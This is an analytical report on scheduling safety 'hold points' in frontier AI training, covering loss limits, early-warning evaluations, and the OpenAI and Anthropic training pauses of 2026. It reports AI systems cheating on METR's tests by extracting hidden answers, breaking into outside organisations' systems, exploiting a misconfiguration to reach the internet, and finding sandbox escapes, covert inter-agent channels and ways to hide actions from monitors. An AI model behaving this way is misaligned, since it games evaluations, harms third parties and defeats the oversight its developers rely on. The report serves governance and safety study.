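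Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with perplexity and other evaluations as common benchmarks. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman also argued that a common standard would let a company be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

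### One test set for several companies

Microsoft quickly showed that two companies can compare their models on this measure. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that its model MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with permission. That is close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser.

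Suleyman called access to OpenAI's test set a special case. He suggested that companies might have to report bits per byte and would need other test sets. A test set taken from OpenAI's code is an awkward basis for a shared rule, because the company would have to give its competitors some of that code or run their models itself. Such a test set also measures only how well a model predicts code. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

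Even losses from one company's series of models can be hard to compare. Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected its chart for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokeniser divides the test text into fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise and the chart would hide some of the improvement between those models. He also reports that OpenAI concedes the amount of test text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

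The shape of the loss trend affects how often reviews fall due. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A company with milestones 0.05 apart would reach a new one about every 27 months at the earlier rate and roughly every four months at the later rate. At the later rate, it would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. A regulator that had set the milestones in 2025 would have planned for far fewer reviews than it now needs. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to earlier investment in research and computing power, and only a small part to automation, though he says AI systems have made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

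### From a limit on models to a hold inside a run

Pachocki's limit applies to the models that companies build. To use it as a hold point, a developer has to know during training when a model is near the limit. Suppose the companies agree on a limit of 0.70.

The developer would first forecast the final loss from small runs. If the forecast for the example run is 0.67, the run is expected to cross the limit, and the reviewer can ask before training begins whether the developer has met the safety milestone. The reviewer can refuse at this stage, before the developer has spent much on the run. Forecasts can be wrong, particularly when a developer first tries a new method at large scale, so the developer would also measure the loss of checkpoints during the run.

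These measurements take little compute or labor, because the model only has to read the test text once and doesn't have to write answers for someone to mark. The developer could run the test every day with almost no overshoot, since loss falls by less than 0.001 a day around day 47 of the example run. This slow decline also makes accuracy more important than frequency. If a small or unrepresentative test set made the loss look 0.01 higher than it was, the hold at 0.70 would come about two weeks late. The rule therefore has to specify how much text to use, and the developer should average the results of several checkpoints.

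A checkpoint also tends to have a higher loss than a finished model that used the same compute. Developers make large adjustments to the weights for most of a run and smaller ones towards the end, and loss drops noticeably during this final stage. The scaling formula describes finished models, so a real run would reach the losses in the table later than the days shown. A developer that waited until a checkpoint measured 0.70 might already have a model that would finish below the limit with a little more training.

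One way to correct for this is to copy the checkpoint, complete the final stage on the copy and measure the result. This takes extra compute, but far less than the run itself. A simpler method is to set the hold above the limit, for example at 0.72. On the invented curve, the run would reach 0.72 on day 29, eighteen days before it reached the limit of 0.70, and the reviewer could examine the model in that time. The margin has the same purpose as the 80% curve at Vermont Yankee.

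At the hold, the reviewer receives an unfinished base model, which doesn't yet follow instructions well and has had no RL. Dangerous-capability tests would show little at this stage, so the developer would first have to train the checkpoint briefly with RL, and doing that seriously could take weeks.

Pachocki also does not say who would decide whether a company had met the milestone. If each company decided for itself, the limit would be a voluntary commitment and the developer's own staff would be the reviewers, which the IAEA's definition of a hold point allows.

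### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December 2026 and then argued against basing a limit on loss. He calls loss an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect what a model learns in RL.

His main evidence compares loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, which the research organisation Epoch AI created, combines results on many benchmarks into a single number. IT之家 reports his figures for OpenAI's models:

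| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI used heavy RL to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 is a larger base model with a lower loss, yet it scores 12 points lower than o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

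Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. He quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

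Epoch AI's measurements show that loss and capability can diverge for long periods. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to RL. OpenAI's loss was still falling by only 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz reads its chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss milestones would have triggered hardly any holds at OpenAI while its models were improving faster than before.

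Pachocki could answer that those abilities were already latent in GPT-4 and that RL brought them out. He says GPT-4's skill at step-by-step reasoning motivated the work that led to reasoning models. Even if the abilities were latent, a reviewer who released a base model at 0.91 in 2023 would have approved everything that OpenAI could later draw out of models at that level. OpenAI took two years to produce o3, so tests on the base model in 2023 could not have shown what it would be able to do.

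The evidence against using loss to set hold points is weaker for 2026. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. OpenAI's advances in mathematics came with a much lower loss, which loss milestones would have captured. Kaplan's comparison also uses an index that Anthropic runs, and the scores of o1 and o3 depend partly on how long they are allowed to reason during a test. Neither point fully explains a gap of 22 points at the same loss.

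Kaplan also expects a limit to encourage developers to manipulate the loss figure. He thinks a limit on pretraining alone could lead them to build smaller base models and rely more on RL, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's published test results give him some support. On its automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, its models score better as they get larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that larger models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested, which could improve their scores without improving their behaviour.

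Kaplan is closer to Pachocki on monitoring. He accepts that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads its written reasoning cannot detect it, and he notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Loss may therefore be a reasonable trigger for a review of whether developers can still monitor the model, even if it is a poor measure of general ability. Kaplan thinks developers can keep track of specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, by making the monitoring models stronger in proportion. He would combine several measures instead of relying on one number.

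### Why loss cannot schedule holds during reinforcement learning

RL is not meant to improve a model's predictions of ordinary text, so loss on the test set does not have to fall during RL, and it can even rise as the model settles into its own way of answering. In the example run, pretraining ends at a loss of about 0.67 and the next milestone is 0.65. The developer could use 4 × 10²⁶ operations on RL, or ten times that, without reaching it. Setting the milestones closer together would not help, because the loss might not fall at all.

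Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that models become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers. A loss limit improves on those laws by accounting for better algorithms, but it still rests on the assumption that capability comes from pretraining.

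A loss schedule can at most control entry to RL. A developer would stop at the end of pretraining and show the final loss to the reviewer, who could then decide how much RL to allow before the next hold. The reviewer might allow ten times the RL compute of the last approved model if the base model is no stronger than before, but only twice as much if its loss is much lower. The loss would then affect the length of the interval, but the holds would still depend on a count of RL operations. This arrangement also assumes that pretraining and RL stay separate. Pachocki notes that algorithmic progress can blur the distinction, and a developer that alternated between the two would have no single point at which to stop.

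Developers can take other measurements during RL. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misaligned behaviour across training steps, partly to help the company decide whether to continue or change a run. Those counts show how the model behaves on its training tasks. To find out whether RL has given the model a dangerous capability, the developer has to test for it directly.

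## Hold points triggered by early-warning evaluations

Early-warning evaluations test directly for the ability that worries the reviewer, such as hacking, and they work during RL as well as pretraining. But evaluators have to design suitable tasks, keep them hard enough, and run them with enough skill to bring out what the model can do.

### Building a trigger

The developer first describes the ability it worries about. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) lists "Critical Capability Levels", each the smallest set of abilities a model would need to open a path to severe harm. A model reaches the hacking level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm.

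A developer cannot test a model against a sentence like that, so it has to break the sentence down into tasks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company's staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past fifteen years and divided each into seven phases. They asked experts what resources the attackers had needed for each phase, and estimated how much of the work AI could take over. The company then chose four skills to test: reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. It wrote 50 challenges with an outside partner and rated 12 of them hard.

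The tasks have to be ones a model would master before it became dangerous. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, gives two conditions: a model that can't do the task very likely lacks the dangerous ability, and the model being tested fails the task even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with a copy of the weights might make. Failure is then good evidence of safety. Some holds will still be false alarms, because passing such a task is only weak evidence of danger. Google DeepMind's multiple-choice biology questions, for example, test knowledge that an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack.

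In its template, METR asks developers to publish two scores for each ability. If a model scores below the first, the developer is confident that it lacks the ability. The second is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. An alert threshold should be set at or below the first score.

The threshold does nothing until somebody runs the test, so the trigger needs a testing interval of its own, in compute or in time.

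The developer also has to write down in advance what must happen after a positive result. This rule should state whether training stops at once or continues while evaluators check the result, who reviews the evidence, and which safeguards must be in place before training resumes. A test with neither a stop nor a reviewer gives a warning but does not create a hold point.

### How wide the margin has to be

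The margin depends mainly on how much a model can improve between one test and the next. Suppose a developer believes that a model able to solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks would be dangerous. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Earlier models gained about 10 percentage points with each doubling of effective compute. The developer tests after every fourfold increase, which is two doublings, and keeps training while the evaluators work, which adds half a doubling before a hold can take effect. It also allows 10 points for abilities the evaluators fail to bring out and 5 points for chance variation in the score. Then

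Alert threshold = D − g × (s + w) − u

Here D is the dangerous score, g is the growth per doubling, s is the number of doublings between tests, w is the number of doublings during a test, and u is the allowance for chance and for abilities the test misses. The result is 80 − 10 × (2 + 0.5) − 15, or 40%.

A model that scores 39% is allowed to continue training, but its true ability could be as high as 54%. It could then reach 79%, just below the dangerous score, before the next test can stop the run.

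Testing more often allows a higher threshold. The table applies the same invented figures to the three intervals that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind once adopted.

| Test after every | Doublings between tests | Possible growth before a hold | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1 | 15 points | 50% |
| 4× | 2 | 25 points | 40% |
| 6× | 2.6 | 31 points | 34% |

A developer that tests rarely has to pause training for weaker models, including many harmless ones. Testing more often lets it wait until the model is closer to the dangerous level, but gives its evaluators more work.

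Growth is the hardest of these quantities to know in advance. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A developer that tested every six months and allowed 10 points for growth at the old rate would now need to allow 19 points, or between 15 and 28 across METR's range. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and ruled out faster growth in training compute, so setting the testing interval in raw operations would not have led to earlier tests.

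The test's scale also matters. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's software tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each multiple of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

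A developer that estimated growth from the short tasks would expect the next tenfold increase too early and set its threshold lower than necessary. Underestimating growth is more dangerous. If a test has an easy stretch between the alert threshold and the dangerous level, a model can cross that margin much faster than its earlier progress suggested.

Individual measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Because the top of the range is more than twice the central estimate, a cautious hold point would trigger when the top of the range reaches the threshold.

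### Three designs

Google DeepMind's first framework, introduced in 2024, combined fixed testing intervals with early-warning tests that left a "safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds. At its introduction, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to be warned before a model reached a critical level.

Version 3.1 no longer sets a fixed interval between assessments. Google DeepMind generally makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. After later rounds of training, it runs less intensive checks on checkpoints and repeats the full assessment if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It sets its alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model reaches those levels before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the thresholds.

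A model that reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds can keep training, so the threshold is not a hold point. The company's experts assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means stronger security and safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from that level, the plan may include a new alert threshold. Even a model at a critical level for misuse needs safeguards against misuse only before external release, though the company has to be satisfied that the weights are secure before developing it further. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and its limited outside accountability.

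Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold in Google DeepMind's hacking test, and the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. By then Google DeepMind had a second set of 13 harder challenges, each a simulated attack with several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The company concluded that the model was past the alert threshold but below the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records the same status for the next version. If the alert threshold had been a hold point, it would have stopped work on one model after another, and the reviewer would have based the decision on Gemini 3 Pro on the second set of challenges.

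The biology threshold moved in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model was at the critical level until it had done further analysis. The company then revised its framework to reflect expected real-world harm more closely. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on a benchmark of biology research tasks. The revision may well have been an improvement, but under a binding schedule the reviewer would have to approve such a change before it took effect.

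The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a lighter design. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some members run inexpensive tests throughout training, such as general benchmarks or perplexity on scientific text, and treat the results as leading indicators. They compare each result with the pattern of earlier models, and a sharp departure from that pattern leads to closer testing. An unexpectedly low score may also lead to closer testing, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. A few developers have begun to build dashboards that track these indicators in real time.

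The Forum describes three kinds of test that take progressively more work:

- Automated comparisons with earlier models take days.
- "Bottleneck" tests check for a specific skill that stands between a novice and serious harm, such as laboratory technique. They can take from a few days to a couple of weeks once the evaluators have the model.
- Threat simulations, in which people attempt a safe version of an attack with and without the model's help, cost so much that the Forum doubts whether developers can run them for every model.

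A developer could therefore check leading indicators daily, but a hold that depended on a bottleneck test would need a week or two of warning. The Forum acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict how benchmark gains will translate into real-world ability. If closer tests confirm a problem, the Forum suggests tighter security and access controls for the rest of the run, which again lets training continue.

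METR's template is closest to a real hold point. For companies behind the frontier, it starts with easy-to-run tests such as the general-knowledge exam MMLU, programming problems, and questions about laboratory protocols. Each company sets its own threshold scores, and METR supplies reference results, such as 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o on the protocol questions. Stricter rules take effect once a model reaches any threshold. The company also uses scaling laws to forecast how much compute it would take to reach one, so that it can prepare.

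Under the stricter rules, the company carries out a resource-intensive evaluation of the first model to cross a threshold. It repeats the evaluation for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Before training further, it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the next stage will not take the model past a dangerous level without the necessary safeguards. An internal committee and an outside organisation must both approve the case, and development halts when it reaches the limit of what the approved case covers. Development also halts if the company can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities.

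In this design, the outside organisation is a named reviewer with the power to refuse, and the length of the next stage depends on the evidence. However, METR warns that the stricter rules may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from a frontier developer's point of view, adds standards for the qualifications and resources of evaluation teams.

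### Abilities that evaluators miss

Weak elicitation lowers a model's score, so the hold comes late or not at all. The 5- to 20-fold gain that Heim and Koessler cited for improvements after pretraining is equivalent to 2.3 to 4.3 doublings of compute. At the invented rate of 10 points per doubling, evaluators who used none of these improvements would underestimate the model by 23 to 43 points, whereas the example allowed for 10. To cover the whole gap, the developer would have to lower its alert threshold from 40% to between 27% and 7%, and a 7% threshold would stop almost any model.

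Competent evaluators use many of those improvements themselves, so the estimates are closer to an upper limit than to a typical error. The estimates also cover general gains rather than gains on dangerous tasks. Direct measurements of what evaluators miss on dangerous tasks are scarce, so the allowance is largely a guess.

The effect of the number of attempts is easier to calculate. Google DeepMind gives its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge and counts the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds. A model with a 2% chance per attempt would solve a challenge 18% of the time with 10 attempts and 98% of the time with 200. An attacker can try many times and only has to succeed once, so a schedule should specify a large number of attempts and keep it the same across tests.

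Defenders of these tests acknowledge the problem and try to limit it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers keep versions of their models that rarely refuse requests, and may train them further in the skill under test. They also work with post-training staff, who know best how to get good results from the model. The Forum advises developers to leave a buffer for better techniques or to give each result an expiry date, because outsiders often find new ways to use a model within months of its release.

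The gap should be smallest for AI research. Google DeepMind points out that other groups are unlikely to put more effort into using its models for machine-learning research than it does. It can therefore look at how much the models speed up its own work, as well as at test scores. This doesn't work for hacking or biological weapons, because the people most motivated to misuse a model are outside the company that developed it.

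### Tests that models outgrow

An alert threshold is only useful while some models still score below it. METR's template gives OpenAI's o1, which scored 91.8%, as a reference point for MMLU. A developer that set an MMLU threshold near that score would learn almost nothing about a frontier model today.

METR's own measure reached its limit in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a suite of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR considers horizons above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. If the dangerous level were 32 hours, another invented figure, an alert threshold at 16 hours would be only one doubling below it, or about four months at the pace METR's original chart showed. The suite could not confirm whether the model had then reached 32 hours.

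In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

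The new tasks leave more room for models to improve, but each test takes longer when METR's staff have to mark the answers by hand, and the model trains further in the meantime. This raises w in the formula, so the alert threshold has to fall.

A test can also be too hard to be informative. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 doesn't show how close it was to completing a full attack. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of such attacks, a model able to complete one in five would still have about a 5% chance of failing them all. Partial credit for each completed stage would help, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring it. Google DeepMind did commission the harder set before models had finished the easier one, which a developer with an early-warning schedule would have to do routinely.

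### How scoring rules change the result

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended on how it treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in a trial submission to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

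| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A schedule with an alert threshold at 16 hours would have let training continue under the first rule and stopped it under the other two. The interval for the estimate that leaves out cheating attempts is so wide because leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

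Whether cheating should count as failure depends on what the test is for. It should if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can do honest software work. In a test that triggers a hold for hacking ability, breaking into the test environment is itself a sign of the dangerous skill, and counting it as failure would lower the scores of the models that ought to cause a hold. Google DeepMind handled a milder case differently. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 hacking challenges through unintended shortcuts, and the company counted both after its experts judged that the model could probably have solved them as intended. This probably did not affect the alert, since the Gemini 2.5 models had solved only six.

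METR had no usable test result for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. This supports the defenders' view that experts can reach a sensible decision when a single test fails. It also means that the test could not have worked as an automatic trigger, because METR's conclusion came from evidence that no alert threshold covered.

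METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement and cautioned the public against treating it as formal oversight. It could not stop OpenAI, so its review was a witness point rather than a hold point. A hold-point schedule could still use METR's method by treating an unreliable result as a reason for a hold. If the three scoring rules produced results on different sides of the threshold, training would stop until the reviewer had examined the disputed attempts.

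### When the result is unclear

If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies the safeguards for that level. In the same situation, METR's template goes further and calls for halting development until the safeguards are in place. Both rules address much of the criticism of early-warning tests, because a weak or saturated test leads to more caution instead of less.

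These hold points delay training, and critics doubt that the tests justify the delay. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and so exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. If he is right, alert thresholds based on benchmarks will stop training earlier than the risk requires. However, ordinary office work is a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker can choose the tasks that suit the model and discard the failures.

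A stricter rule for doubtful results also becomes more burdensome as models improve. Once every frontier model passes the test, the developer can't rule out danger for any of them, and training stays on hold until somebody builds a harder test or the developer installs the full safeguards. Developers therefore have a strong reason to write new tests early, and a reason to prefer rules that let training continue after an unclear result, as Google DeepMind's framework does once the weights are secure.

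## What set off the training pauses of 2026

On 7 August 2026, an inconclusive result left OpenAI unable to rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused every part of the Astra project that fell short of a new security standard. Most of its other pauses that year followed security incidents. The first came in July, after OpenAI agents taking part in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning over the summer. It later delayed the start of a pretraining run, and says no incident caused the delay.

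The table lists the training pauses that the two companies have made public. In each case the company itself decided when to stop and when to restart.

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | What the company wanted before restarting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face incident | Model use in research clusters, where a run could execute code or reach the internet | A safer way to execute code, then a check of each workload | Varied by workload |
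| OpenAI, by early August | Probably the same incident | RL on the latest models intended for release | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Finding that Astra might be at the Critical level | Astra work below the new security standard | Each workload moved to a compliant environment | Varied; many still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, August | The incident and the Astra finding | Largest planned RL run | Smaller runs, tested safeguards, more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
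| Anthropic, summer | Probably incidents disclosed in July | Higher-risk RL environments | – | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model got past network limits | RL and internal use of frontier models | Simulated attacks, repairs, better monitoring | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Company choice | Start of pretraining for the next model | Better security for the weights, better alignment | At least six weeks |

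### OpenAI in July and August

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. RL on programming tasks requires executing code, so a stop like this affects training as well as testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI explains that it restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly and then decided workload by workload what could resume.

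The same post disclosed the two-week pause in RL. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the incident and the Astra finding, but the dates suggest that the incident set off this pause. The company wrote as if the two weeks were already over, which means the pause began by 4 August. It reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, though early results may have been coming in when the pause began. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weak points (known as red-teaming) and extend monitoring to more runs.

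The Astra finding came from several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI applied the definition in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which places a model at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below.

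Three groups take part in such a decision under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards; senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation; and a board committee oversees the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a capability trigger delaying work on a model.

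The hold was partial. Training and testing of Astra continued in environments that met the new standard, while a significant number of other workloads waited for engineers to move them, with priority given to safety and alignment work. OpenAI did not say how far Astra's training had progressed when it ran the evaluations, so outsiders cannot calculate the overshoot.

OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run the longest. It wanted to train and test at a smaller scale first, to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It lifted the hold on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Of OpenAI's summer pauses, this one most resembles a nuclear hold point, because it blocked one specific step and the company had announced what kind of evidence it wanted first.

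### The September pause

By September, OpenAI had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built an offline collection of web pages for models to use instead. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused frontier training, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

OpenAI then had teams of agents, powered by its best hacking models, try to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines and a hidden channel for passing messages between agents. They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11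 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

This evidence is better than a bare assurance, since OpenAI tried hard to defeat its own defences and published some of what it found. But it also chose the attackers, set the time limit and judged the result. An earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

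Accounts differ slightly on which incidents caused the pause. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, connects it to a series of incidents that included unauthorised access to government websites, while OpenAI points to the escape on 20 September. OpenAI also says that it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Later that month it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but this did not stop a training run.

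### Anthropic's two pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A month later, Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the simulated setting in which a model attempts its tasks, so a developer can switch off the risky ones and keep training in the others. The timing suggests that the break-ins triggered the pause.

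The second pause delayed pretraining. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

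If his account is right, an incident was not the immediate cause, though the summer's events may have influenced Anthropic's view of what standard the next model needed to meet. The delay also began before 5 November, when METR published its findings on the speed of Anthropic's research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, notes that the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights against theft.

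According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the time. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Before using major algorithmic advances in training, it assesses whether they are safe and whether it can still monitor the resulting models.

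Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start, so outsiders cannot check the delay. The commentary accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. On thezvi, Mowshowitz similarly notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic ever concludes that it cannot build AI safely, but does not explain how the company would find that out.

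Anthropic also adopted a fixed waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei calls this an experiment. The period starts when training ends, so the rule delays the model's contribution to its successor but does not pause the training run.

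### The rules OpenAI has written since

In August, OpenAI had already set out a rule for stopping runs when its monitors detect something dangerous. The monitors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. If the alert suggests that a model has breached a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring covers RL and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

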